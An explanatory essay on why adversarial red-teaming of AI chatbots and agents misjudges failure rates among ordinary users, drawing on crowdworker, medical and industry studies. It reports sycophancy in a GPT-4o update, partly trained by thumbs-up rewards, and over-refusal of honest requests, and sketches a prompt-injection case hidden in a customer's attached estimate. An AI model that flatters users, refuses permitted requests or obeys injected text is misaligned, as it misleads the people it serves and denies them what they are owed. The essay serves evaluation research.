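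After each message, the workers saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. The researchers did this to double the chances of catching bad behaviour, so we can't treat the results as the rate at which users would get harmful replies. The workers rated about 35 per cent of their attacks as successful, but that figure combines results from models of several kinds and sizes, so it isn't the failure rate of any one model. Nearly half of the attacks went to a single model, because the researchers wanted extra training data from it.

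The data are better suited to comparing models. Ganguli and colleagues assigned workers to models at random, and the workers didn't know which model they had. When the researchers adjusted for some workers being much more active or more skilled than others, their main conclusions held, including that models trained on people's preferences became harder to attack as they got larger. An odd group of testers can show that one model resists them better than another, even if they can't show how often either would fail with ordinary people. The ranking could still change with different testers, since a model that is good at resisting insults might handle refunds badly.

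### When an employer would rather not know

Unlike a crowdworker, an employee who finds a failure may cause trouble for people she knows by delaying her own company's product. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China whose work was red-teaming or closely related to it. Some worked at technology companies, some at universities, and a few on government projects. Fifteen were men, the average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year's experience. The researchers found them through social networks and personal referrals, so they are not a representative sample of red teamers in China or elsewhere.

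Eleven interviewees said that testing began only after developers had built the software, and four said that it sometimes began just before release. By then, acting on a serious finding is expensive. One interviewee recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the testers should let the defenders win to save trouble later. Another said that managers ordered his team to stop attacking a weather prediction system after the attacks exposed a basic flaw. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers.

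Crowdworkers who are paid per set of conversations have a reason to produce many quick attacks, while a junior employee with an impatient boss has a reason to find few problems. If both groups tested the same agent, they might report very different numbers of failures even if they were equally skilled. When a company hears of no problems, the testers' incentives may be part of the reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that a lack of identified risks doesn't imply that the risks are low, and that the make-up of the team and its instructions can significantly influence the results.

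Instructions can also narrow a test so much that it represents hardly any users. An expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms, and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. At a social media company, four people were each responsible for a different part of a keyword list. Such a test covers the list well but misses problems that don't involve its keywords, such as bad advice about a divorce given in polite language.

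Ren and colleagues concluded that subtle risks to vulnerable users go unnoticed until after release. Their evidence is indirect, because nobody compared the harms testers found before release with those that appeared afterwards. The interviews do show that few testers used any research on users. When asked whom they were trying to protect, testers gave vague answers: teenagers, gullible people, or the customers of a shopping site. One company did include users in its tests, but it chose especially aggressive ones and asked them to cause disruption.

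The most convincing example comes from a team that built an AI for psychological therapy with advice from psychologists. The therapy questionnaires were sound in themselves, but when the AI sent them, users often became confused or dissatisfied, and many grew impatient with the length, so the team shortened them. An adversarial tester would probably have missed this problem, because an overly long questionnaire doesn't break any rules. The psychologists didn't foresee it either, which suggests that an expert on a group of people can be a poor substitute for the people themselves.

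### Testers also decide what counts as a failure

The shoe shop can check whether a refund broke its rules, but many failures are matters of judgement, such as whether a reply was insulting or advice was irresponsible. Ganguli and colleagues took a sample of 1,000 attacks and had three people other than the attacker rate how successful each one was. Agreement among the reviewers and the attacker was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. When the researchers reduced the five-point ratings to success or failure, agreement rose to 0.49, still not very high. The failure rate therefore depends partly on who does the rating.

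For *STAR*, a red-teaming project at Google DeepMind, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) recruited 313 people in the United States to attack a chatbot, rate other people's conversations, or do both. The testers followed instructions that a program had assembled from a rule to break, a level of aggression, a purpose to imitate and, for some rules, a group of people to attack. The researchers paid them for their time, which removed the incentive to rush.

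When a tester had tried to get the chatbot to make hateful or stereotyped remarks about a group, such as Black women, the researchers tried to have members of that group rate the conversation. Group members said the chatbot had broken the rule in 45 per cent of cases, compared with 39 per cent for outsiders. The figures were 50 and 41 per cent for hate speech, and 44 and 41 per cent for stereotypes, where chance could easily explain the difference.

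Members of the group objected more often than outsiders when the chatbot merely alluded to the group or repeated a flattering stereotype about it. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the chatbot didn't challenge a user's offensive remark, and readier to excuse a reply that came with a disclaimer. The two sets of raters were partly looking for different things, so matching raters to the group changed what they objected to as well as making the ratings stricter.

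Suppose a company collects 1,000 conversations in which testers tried to provoke hate speech. If its raters judged as these did, outsiders would count about 410 failures and members of the groups would count about 500 in the same conversations. The real effect could be smaller or larger, because members of the groups rated 62 per cent of the conversations and outsiders rated the other 38 per cent, and the two sets may have differed. Raters also agreed only moderately overall. When two of them disagreed strongly, a third person read their reasons and added a rating, and the researchers kept all three.

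The people harmed by a shop agent's failure may not fall into any of the usual demographic categories. If the agent says a refund will take "a few days" and it takes three weeks, an employee may consider the answer slightly imprecise, but a customer who needed the money for rent would call it a failure. The shop could discover this difference by asking customers to rate some of the conversations, even if employees conducted them.

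### Does background change which failures people find?

*STAR* also tested this, with half of the attacks on each group meant to come from its own members and half from outsiders. Members got the model to break at least one rule in 41 per cent of their attempts, and outsiders in 35 per cent. Outsiders were slightly more successful at getting it to break the rule named in the instructions, at 29 per cent compared with 26 per cent for members. Neither difference was statistically significant.

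The data don't justify concluding that a tester's background matters when she rates conversations but not when she attacks, because two groups can succeed equally often and find completely different failures. The testers were also told which rule to break, whom to target and how hard to push, which left fewer ways for their own experience to affect what they tried.

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, a group that often faces prejudice in South Korea. The participants spent 45 minutes trying to make chatbots express that prejudice, and rated 52 of their 82 attempts as successful.

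Some attacks clearly came from the testers' own lives. A private tutor had heard that parents in one district wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, so he asked a chatbot to imagine such a parent interviewing a tutor from a regional university and then phoning a friend to talk about the tutor. An engineer at an AI company might never have thought of that phone call, but the study can't show this because it had no outsiders for comparison. The researchers also gave the testers templates for attacks, including the most popular approach, in which the chatbot plays a prejudiced character.

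Kim and colleagues screened applicants for this study for signs of trauma and turned away seven who might have suffered from the task. This was plainly right, since distress rose considerably even among the people they accepted. But it also excluded the people whom a hurtful reply might harm most, which makes it hard for testers to resemble vulnerable users. Any responsible red-teaming of this sort will have the same gap, however diverse its testers are.

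### What users report when something goes wrong

Weidinger and colleagues compared their testers' conversations with three other collections. One came from the crowdworkers of Ganguli and colleagues, and another from a public contest at the 2023 DEF CON hacking conference. The third contained conversations from 2023 that users of a chatbot had flagged because the chatbot did something they didn't want. The researchers used software to place conversations with similar content close together on a map, divided the map into 20 regions, and labelled each region by hand. The table shows the share of each collection in some of these regions, calculated from the counts in *STAR*.

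| Topic | Crowdworkers | DEF CON contest | *STAR* testers | Users who flagged a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | under 1% | under 1% | 1% | 30% |
| Image analysis and software | under 1% | under 1% | 0% | 13% |
| Refusals and questions about AI training | 3% | 18% | 1% | 11% |
| Crime, drugs, explosives and other malicious acts | 45% | 9% | 7% | 4% |
| Racism and bias about gender | 6% | 3% | 42% | 4% |
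| Passwords, personal and financial data | 3% | 25% | under 1% | 3% |

Advice and software made up about 44 per cent of the conversations that users flagged, but no more than about 1 per cent of any collection from testers. The crowdworkers concentrated on crime and malice, which users rarely complained about. The three groups of testers also differed greatly from one another.

Much of this difference comes from the testers' instructions. The *STAR* testers wrote so much about race and gender because the researchers had told many of them to. They were a much more varied group than the earlier crowdworkers (24 per cent were Black and 13 per cent Hispanic, although only about 4 per cent were 55 or older), but the topics of their conversations were no closer to the users' complaints.

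The flagged conversations show what people complained about, though, not everything they did, so they are not an operational profile. If advice accounts for 30 per cent of complaints, it might account for 10 per cent of all use or for 60. Someone who follows bad advice without realising it's bad won't flag the conversation, and a criminal who gets the help he wanted has no reason to complain. The figure of 4 per cent for malicious topics may therefore greatly underestimate or overestimate the share of users with bad intentions.

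Some of the gap between testers and users also comes from the software. The *STAR* testers couldn't upload documents, so they couldn't find some of the failures that users encountered. The chatbots differed too, and the map may have separated some conversations because of their style. Still, style alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 30 per cent and less than 1 per cent. The comparison is strong evidence that these testers spent little time on the things that annoyed users most, at least with chatbots in 2023. An agent that handles refunds in 2026 will get a different mix of requests, so its owner would need to collect a new sample.

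The length of a conversation also depends on the test. Researchers asked the crowdworkers for four turns, and most of their attacks lasted between one and four. The *STAR* testers were encouraged to continue for 10 to 15 turns and averaged about 16, while the Korean participants averaged about 7. We can't infer from these numbers how long a user with money at stake would persist. Users may also pay less attention than testers, who have to read every reply to rate it. A user who leaves an agent to work on a task may see only the result.

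### How common is hostile use?

A company with records of real conversations can try to count the hostile ones, but it first has to define "hostile". In the shoe shop, a customer who lies about new boots arriving with holes can write the same message as one who is telling the truth. Someone who asks the agent for a rude poem may break the shop's rules without wanting to cheat anybody. The percentage of conversations that break the shop's policy therefore can't be used as the percentage with people who want the agent to fail.

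Software has to do most of the counting, and its mistakes can badly distort the count when hostile conversations are rare. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 conversations are hostile. A detector catches 80 of them but also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the 9,900 honest ones, which is 198. Most of the 278 flags are therefore false, and if the shop counts them all, it will conclude that 2.8 per cent of its conversations are hostile, nearly three times the true share.

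If the shop knows how often the detector makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the figure:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this is (2.78 − 2) ÷ (80 − 2), or 1 per cent. The result is sensitive to the assumed false-alarm rate. If the shop believed that rate was 1 per cent instead of 2, the result would be about 2.3 per cent. To find the two error rates, someone has to read a random sample of conversations, including ones that the detector passed, and decide which were hostile. Other people may disagree with those decisions, as they do whenever conversations are rated.

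A detector can also make mistakes when it is used for a task it wasn't built for. Ganguli and colleagues used a model to score how harmful their workers' intentions were, based on short descriptions of the planned attacks. They acknowledged that they had trained the model on an AI's replies, not on people's plans. It scored the plans as less harmful than the replies, although everyone who wrote a plan had agreed to attack. Similarly, a shop's detector might catch a customer who swears at the agent but miss one who submits a neatly forged receipt. The formula can't correct this error if the receipt also fools the person who checks the sample.

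### Text from people who are not users

Even a perfect sample of customers would leave out some of the people who influence an agent. The refund agent reads a courier's tracking page, emails from suppliers and documents that customers attach. People other than the customers wrote most of this text, and some may want to manipulate the agent. In a technique called prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or file, hoping the agent will follow it.

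A customer may send an AI agent hidden instructions without knowing it. Suppose she gets a written estimate from a cobbler for repairing her boots and sends the file to the shop whose agent will read it. At the bottom, in tiny pale letters, the cobbler has added a line that tells any AI to approve the full price and recommend his business. Everything the customer typed was honest. If the shop tests the agent with a thousand customers like her but has its own staff supply the documents, the tests will not reveal this failure.

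Text from outsiders can also mislead the agent when nobody intends harm. A courier's page may show a parcel as delivered when it is still in a van, or an old web page may give a return rule that the shop abolished last year. To measure how often such sources lead the agent to make mistakes, the shop would have to sample them as well as its customers.

In Project Vend's first phase, the staff of Andon Labs played the wholesalers. The trial therefore could not have shown how the agent would deal with a real wholesaler who wanted to overcharge it, even if the customers had closely resembled the public.

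## Which failures do adversarial testers miss?

Testers and users bring up different topics, and they also behave differently once a conversation has started. So a tester and a customer can ask the refund agent about the same pair of boots and run into different failures.

A tester who wants to trick the agent has to give it a clear and complete case to judge. To get a refund for boots that the shop never sold, she makes up an order number, a date and a defect, and puts them all in her message. An honest customer may write "they leak, what now" and forget to mention that she bought the boots in a sale with different return rules, so the agent has to find out the details it needs to judge her case.

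Testers also tend to stop when the agent breaks a rule, since that was their goal. If the agent promises a forbidden refund, the tester saves the conversation and tries another trick, so nobody learns how the agent responds when a customer asks a week later where her money is. Testers also don't have to act on the agent's answers, so they can miss problems that appear only when someone does. For example, a customer may misunderstand correct return instructions and post her boots to the wrong address.

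Few testers return to a product over several weeks, as people with a lasting problem do. *More than Decision Support* (2026), a diary study of patients who used language models, recruited people who had an active health concern and expected several medical visits in the following month. For one of its 25 participants, a 21-year-old with a perforated eardrum, the study lists 13 visits and eight AI products. An afternoon of red-teaming is unlikely to reveal whether a product's advice in the first week contradicts its advice in the fourth.

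These are reasons to expect a gap, but they don't establish its size. The best measurement of how much ordinary behaviour matters comes from medicine.

### The same models, alone and with the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine that they were ill (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026; titled *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* in a 2025 preprint). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action in each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario. Participants read one or two scenarios, decided what care they needed, and named the conditions they had in mind.

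The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups each used one language model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each group supplied 600 responses, and its make-up roughly matched the UK's adult population.

When the researchers gave the models the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2 per cent. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

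| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named a relevant condition while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Command R+ was the worst of the three alone and did best in conversation, although its lead there is small enough to be chance.

On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 per cent of conversations, compared with 95 per cent when given the full text, so participants had presumably left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the participant added more later.

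Relevant conditions were also lost after the model had named them. The models named at least one in about 69 per cent of conversations, but fewer than 34.5 per cent of participants' final answers included one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only about a third were correct. Participants were not much better at picking out the correct ones, which made up 38.7 per cent of the conditions in their answers.

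On these figures, missing context accounts for about 26 of the 60 percentage points lost, and at least 34 were lost between the model's reply and the participant's answer. Later authors have mostly blamed missing context. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), for instance, attributes the gap to users' difficulty in providing it. Some of the later loss may be an effect of the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Someone who wrote down only one of the model's two suggestions reduced their chance of being right without necessarily having misunderstood anything.

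An adversarial tester would probably miss both losses. She would supply the facts her attack needed, and she would judge the model's reply without considering how a worried person would interpret it. This is an inference from how such testers behave, because Bean and colleagues didn't include any.

Their participants weren't quite users either. They worked from a page listing symptoms rather than from an illness of their own, and they earned £2.25 whatever they decided. A real patient may try harder to explain her symptoms, but she has no such page to work from. One participant seems to have withheld a fact on purpose, as a tester might, to check the model's suggestions against it later.

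The researchers also tried two tests without human participants, and neither predicted how people would do. The first used 236 medical licensing exam questions on the same conditions as the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on the exam questions while its users scored below 20 per cent on the matching scenario. In the second test, GPT-4o played the patient. These simulated patients did better than people, naming a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases and choosing the right course of action in 57.3 per cent. They were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. How often they named a relevant condition in a given scenario was unrelated to how often people did.

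### Newer models and people with real symptoms

Companies have since replaced the three models in that study, which date from 2024. Three studies published in 2026 used other models and are relevant to parts of the result, but none repeated the experiment with members of the public and a control group.

Unlike Bean and colleagues, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) studied people with real symptoms. In *SymptomAI*, these Google researchers randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five agents built on Google's Gemini. One agent let the user guide the conversation. The other four drew out more information, either by asking questions or by extending the conversation before the final diagnosis. These four were about 28 per cent more accurate on average. A diagnosis counted as correct if it was among the agent's top five. The researchers could check accuracy only for the 1,228 participants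 who reported a clinician's diagnosis.

An agent can therefore interview people to recover some of what they leave out. The study doesn't show whether the agent also helps them understand the answer, because it scored the agent's list of diagnoses and not what participants concluded from it.

Models don't reliably question patients before giving advice unless someone tells them to. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, wrote four cases that began with a vague message, such as "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". In July 2026 they sent these to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 9 of the 12 first replies, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. The vomiting patient was a diabetic who had skipped her insulin, but none of the models asked her about long-term illness or medicines.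 Instructing the models to ask questions first reduced the 9 to 0, but only one of the three then asked that patient about illness or medicines at the start.

The exception was a patient who wrote "chest hurt". All three models began their replies with emergency warnings and asked questions. They were most careful when the message sounded dangerous, which is the kind of message one would expect from a tester looking for dangerous behaviour. The evidence is thin. The researchers wrote the cases to illustrate the problem, ran each one once, and had no human participants, so nine out of twelve is not an estimate of how often the models would fail patients.

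Artificial tests can also produce failures that users would never meet. An earlier study reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, underestimated the urgency of 51.6 per cent of emergencies. The study's prompts resembled an exam, with four lettered options and no clarifying questions allowed. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) tested five newer models on 17 scenarios of their own. The models judged urgency correctly in 63.6 per cent of cases in the exam format and 70.1 per cent when the messages read like a patient's. In one asthma case, GPT-5.2 picked the right letter in 4 of 25 attempts but gave the right advice in its own words in all 25. The researchers couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself, so its failure rate among real patients remains unknown, but the exam format clearly isn't a safe way to estimate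 it.

### An update that users liked

People who use a system for their own ordinary purposes can miss a failure too. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the tests before the release.

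The model generally did well on automated tests of its personality and of skills such as maths and coding. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although some of its researchers were working on related problems. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. They also covered questions about suicide and health, but a model can answer those sensibly and still praise a user's plan to quit his job that night.

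OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who received the new version seemed to like it. The company's expert testers were less happy. Nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, and some worried more about changes in tone and style, but some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI had to choose between the experts' unease and the good results from everything else. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The release began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday OpenAI had seen the problem and changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

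The users in the trial almost certainly resembled ChatGPT's other users more closely than the experts did. The trial failed because it measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like flattery, at least at first. Someone praised for a rash plan may not regret the plan for months, and may never blame the chatbot. OpenAI admitted in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

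Worse, the training had a similar bias. The update had added a reward for replies that users gave a thumbs-up, and OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. If so, OpenAI had partly trained the model to win the kind of approval that the trial later measured. A larger trial of the same kind would only have made the company more confident.

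The experts did better, but it's hard to say how much better. OpenAI didn't report how many of them felt uneasy, or how often they had felt the same about updates that turned out fine. If testers complain about half of all updates, a company can't hold back a release every time.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. Volunteers might use the model long enough for the initial appeal of its compliments to fade, but they might not resemble the 500 million people who, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, were using ChatGPT every week.

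### Tay and Bing

Two earlier Microsoft chatbots show that a company can overlook either hostile users or ordinary ones. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that posted on Twitter. Within 24 hours, a group of people had mounted a coordinated attack, and Tay was posting offensive words and images. In an apology quoted in *“Not Understanding” was Tay’s Vulnerability?* (Durusau, 2016), Microsoft vice-president Peter Lee wrote that the company had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", so adversarial testers can evidently miss what other adversaries will do.

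In February 2023, Microsoft let a limited group of people chat with its search engine, Bing. After a week, it reported in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or be provoked into a tone Microsoft had not intended. A few sessions had lasted two hours. Some people were chatting for entertainment, which the company hadn't fully envisioned. In a later post, Microsoft said it would not typically find such long and intricate sessions in internal testing.

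Long sessions were uncommon among users too. A spokesperson told Fortune (2023) that 90 per cent of conversations had fewer than 15 messages, and Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* reported that about 1 per cent had 50 or more. Depending on whether "messages" includes Bing's replies, between 1 and 10 per cent of conversations were long enough for problems to arise. A million conversations would include at least 10,000 of that length, while a tester who starts a new conversation for each trick might have none.

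### When an attack and an honest request expose the same weakness

Attacks can still help us predict how an agent will fail with honest users if the same weakness causes failures with both groups. Anthropic suspected that its Project Vend agent was eager to please, which would explain the discounts people coaxed from it and perhaps its careless prices for tungsten cubes. If that eagerness explains both, the pranksters quickly exposed a fault that would also have cost the shop money with polite customers.

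To find out whether two failures share a cause, one can fix the first and see whether the second changes. Suppose the shoe shop retrains its agent to resist coaxing, so that staff can no longer talk it into refunds, and gives the new version to a randomly chosen half of its customers. If the new version also makes fewer mistaken refunds to honest customers than the old one does, a shared cause becomes much more likely. The shop should check that customers who are owed refunds still get them, because an agent that refused every request would also make fewer mistaken refunds.

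A fix that helps with only one of the failures is harder to interpret. If the shop blocks every message from someone claiming to be the owner, that trick will stop working and the honest mistakes will continue. But the agent may be as eager to please as before, so the result is little evidence about whether eagerness caused both failures. A useful test has to change the suspected cause, which here is the agent's eagerness.

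Project Vend's second phase was a rough test of this kind. After Anthropic told the agent to research prices, ordinary trade improved but staff could still trick it. This is weak evidence that careless pricing and gullibility have different causes. Anthropic made other changes too, and even if both problems came from eagerness to please, a rule about research might fix only the pricing.

OpenAI could have run a cleaner test by trying to talk two versions of GPT-4o, one of them known to be sycophantic, out of their rules in the same ways. If the sycophantic version had given in more often, that would suggest the training that made it flatter honest users had also made it easier to attack. OpenAI reports no such comparison in its long account of the failure.

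For Bing, a shared cause is quite plausible. Microsoft thought that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering. Persistent attackers would be good at finding this problem because they talk for so long, and their findings should apply to any friendly user who does the same. Microsoft also thought that the model tended to copy the user's tone, but that matters mainly when the user is unpleasant.

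In the medical cases of Hua and colleagues, by contrast, the models needed no special instruction to correct a patient's dangerous plan in 8 of the 9 relevant cases once the patient had stated it. They were much worse at asking about dangers the patient hadn't mentioned. They would have done well on a test in which people announce dangerous plans, and the test would have missed this problem.

### Fixes that harm honest users

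Protecting against rare failures can make a system worse for everyone else. Microsoft limited Bing to five exchanges per session and 50 per day because of what it called "a handful of cases" in which long chats caused trouble. It noted that the vast majority of people found their answers within five exchanges, but about one conversation in ten had contained 15 messages or more, so the limit would have cut off at least a tenth of conversations. Users asked for longer chats, and within days Microsoft raised the limits to six and 60.

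The same thing happens on a smaller scale when a system refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, which is known as over-refusal. Red-teaming alone can't detect over-refusal because it contains no honest requests.

Suppose the shop's staff get forbidden refunds 30 per cent of the time by falsely claiming that a manager promised them one. The shop tells the agent to reject every such claim. The staff's success rate falls to zero, and they report that the fix worked perfectly. Among the next 10,000 customers, 40 lie about a promise and 160 tell the truth. The new rule prevents about 12 false refunds, but if the agent used to pay the honest customers, it also denies 160 people refunds that the shop had promised them.

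Users complain about refusals, which were one topic in the flagged conversations that Weidinger and colleagues studied. But those complaints don't measure the rate of over-refusal, since some of the refusals may have been justified.

In medicine, an overly cautious model might send everybody to hospital. Bean and colleagues pointed out that companies may have an incentive to build such models, and checked whether excessive caution had affected their participants. People who used a model did not rate their scenarios as significantly more urgent than the control group did, and all four groups tended to underestimate the urgency. This suggests that over-caution was not a problem with the three models tested, which were from 2024, but companies have changed their models many times since.

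Adversarial testers can also miss when an agent becomes too suspicious of the people it serves. The agent that *Fortune*'s editors attacked rejected their forged letter, but it may have either recognised the forgery or been prepared to reject any letter. Someone would have had to send it a real letter to find out.

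## How can failures found by testers be turned into a failure rate for users?

If the shoe shop's staff get the agent to make a mistake in a quarter of their test conversations, the shop still doesn't know how often the agent will fail with customers. The shop can sometimes work out that rate if it knows who tested the agent, who will use it, and how often it fails with each kind of person. The calculation is easy, but reliable numbers for it are hard to get.

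Suppose the shop sorts conversations into three groups. Ordinary customers ask for what they believe they are owed, bargainers ask for more, and attackers lie or use tricks to get money. For each group, w is its share of customers' conversations, v is its share of testers' conversations, and p is the agent's failure rate with that group. Then:

users' failure rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

testers' failure rate = v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + v₃p₃

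The two rates would be equal if each group made up the same share of testers as of users, or if the agent failed equally often with every group. If neither is true, the shop can measure p separately for each group of testers, multiply it by w, the group's share of users, instead of v, its share of testers, and add the results. This is called reweighting, and pollsters use it when their sample includes too many people from one age group.

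Reweighting works only if the testers included every group and each group behaved in the test as it does in use. The shop may not notice when either condition fails. A member of staff who plays an ordinary customer is counted as one, but she gives her order number and writes clearly, so the measured p is too low. If the agent gives in only to people who persist, as the agents in Andon Labs' office shops tended to, bargainers who stop after two messages need a separate group from those who send twenty. The shop could use finer groups, but three aims, five kinds of request and four languages already make 60, and an afternoon of testing would leave many of them nearly empty.

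### The refund agent in numbers

The figures below are invented. A failure is any wrong decision about a refund, including a refusal to pay one that the shop owes.

| Group | Share of users | Share of testers | Failure rate | Loss per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers | 97% | 10% | 0.2% | $5 |
| Bargainers | 2.9% | 30% | 5% | $20 |
| Attackers | 0.1% | 60% | 40% | $2,000 |

In 10,000 conversations with users, we would expect about 19 failures with ordinary customers, 15 with bargainers and 4 with attackers, which is a failure rate of about 0.38 per cent. In 10,000 conversations with testers, the same agent would fail about 2,552 times, or 25.5 per cent of the time. That is 67 times the rate for users. About half of the failures with users involve ordinary customers, but fewer than one in a thousand of the failures in testing come from testers who behave like ordinary customers.

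Now suppose the shop makes the agent more suspicious. The attackers' success rate halves to 20 per cent, but the failure rate with ordinary customers doubles to 0.4 per cent because the agent now rejects some honest claims. The testers' failure rate falls to 13.5 per cent, and the staff report that they have nearly halved the problem, but the users' failure rate has risen to 0.55 per cent.

On these figures, the shop should still keep the fix. Before it, the expected loss per conversation was about $0.84, and attackers caused 95 per cent of that although they accounted for only 4 failures in 38. After it, the expected loss is about $0.45, because the shop saves $0.40 per conversation on attackers and loses about a cent more on ordinary customers. The estimate of $5 for each failure with an ordinary customer is probably too low, since a customer who is wrongly refused a refund may never come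 back, but the fix would lose money overall only if each of those failures cost more than about $206.

So the users' failure rate can rise even when the testers' failure rate or the losses fall. To judge the fix, a shop needs to know the failure rate and the cost for each group, and who bears that cost. The shop loses the $2,000, but an honest customer who gets no refund loses her own money, and adding the two amounts together hides this difference.

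### Missing groups and uncertain shares

If the test left out a group entirely, the agent's failure rate with that group could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, so the range of possible overall rates for users is as wide as that group's share of use. Suppose the shop tested ordinary customers and bargainers but no attackers. The two tested groups contribute 0.339 percentage points to the users' rate, and attackers could add at most 0.1, so the true rate lies between 0.339 and 0.439 per cent. The expected loss is much less certain, at anywhere from $0.04 to $2.04 per conversation, because each failure with an attacker is so expensive.

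If the shop tested only bargainers and attackers, the users' failure rate could be anywhere between about 0.19 and 97.2 per cent. The shop would have learned almost nothing about the rate, however many hours its staff spent testing. The same is true of a shop that does only red-teaming.

The shares can be wrong too. Attackers are hard to count because they are rare and detectors raise false alarms, as explained above. If they account for 0.3 per cent of conversations instead of 0.1, the users' failure rate rises only from 0.38 to 0.46 per cent, but the expected loss nearly triples, to about $2.44.

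Reweighting also can't make up for a lack of data. If the staff hold 1,000 test conversations in the proportions shown in the table, only 100 represent ordinary customers. There is an 82 per cent chance that none of these 100 will go wrong. The shop would then estimate the users' failure rate at about 0.19 per cent, half the true figure, even if it had measured the other groups perfectly. If one of the 100 went wrong, the estimate would be about 1.2 per cent, three times the true figure. The shop could avoid such errors by holding far more ordinary conversations.

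### Testing in proportion to use

The operational profile comes from software engineering. Musa's *The Operational Profile* (1996) explains that it was originally meant to specify how people use a system, so that tests could be as realistic as possible and measurements of reliability would reflect that use. Musa's *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, published by StickyMinds, gives an example adapted from an AT&T project, a system that forwarded calls and faxes to other numbers. Engineers listed the system's operations, estimated how often each would occur, and divided 500 test cases in the same proportions. Processing a fax call made up an estimated 17 per cent of operations, so it got 85 test cases.

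Musa let engineers depart from strict proportion in two ways. They could test critical operations more often, and within an operation they chose among kinds of input with equal probability. A local call might therefore appear in the tests as often as a much rarer kind of call, much as in Crutchfield's experiment with rats. The share of tests that fail is then not quite the users' failure rate. But because the engineers chose the proportions, they know v exactly and can reweight the results if they also know how common each kind of input is in use.

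Musa argued that companies unsure how people will use a new product usually have the data on their business side, from an earlier release or from the case for building the product. He added that even a flawed profile of use is much better than none. He taught courses on the method, so he wasn't a neutral judge, but his argument is reasonable for ordinary refund requests, because the shop has years of emails about leaking boots. Those emails are a poorer guide to bargaining and attacks, because customers wrote them to human staff, and people may try things with an AI agent that they wouldn't try with a person, as the haggling at Andon Market suggests.

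*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) gives an upper bound on the chance that a program fails on its next run. If the program started with N faults and has been through T tests, and programmers removed each fault the first time it caused a failure, that chance is less than N ÷ (2.718 × T). With 10 faults and 1,000 tests, the bound is about 0.37 per cent. A fault that often causes failures has probably been found by then, and one that rarely does adds little to the chance of failure. The bound assumes that the pattern of use stays the same, and a change in use matters most for the parts of the program that were tested least.

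Bishop then changed the pattern of use in a tiny imagined program. It has a section that always runs and two branches of equal length, only one of which runs each time. If 99 per cent of tests take one branch but users divide evenly between the two, the bound rises about 17-fold, almost entirely because of the rarely tested branch. If the tests divide evenly and 99 per cent of users take one branch, the bound doesn't change. He also described a commercial teleswitch whose reliability dropped suddenly after about a tenth of a year of use, and suggested that the move from field trials to full operation might explain the drop.

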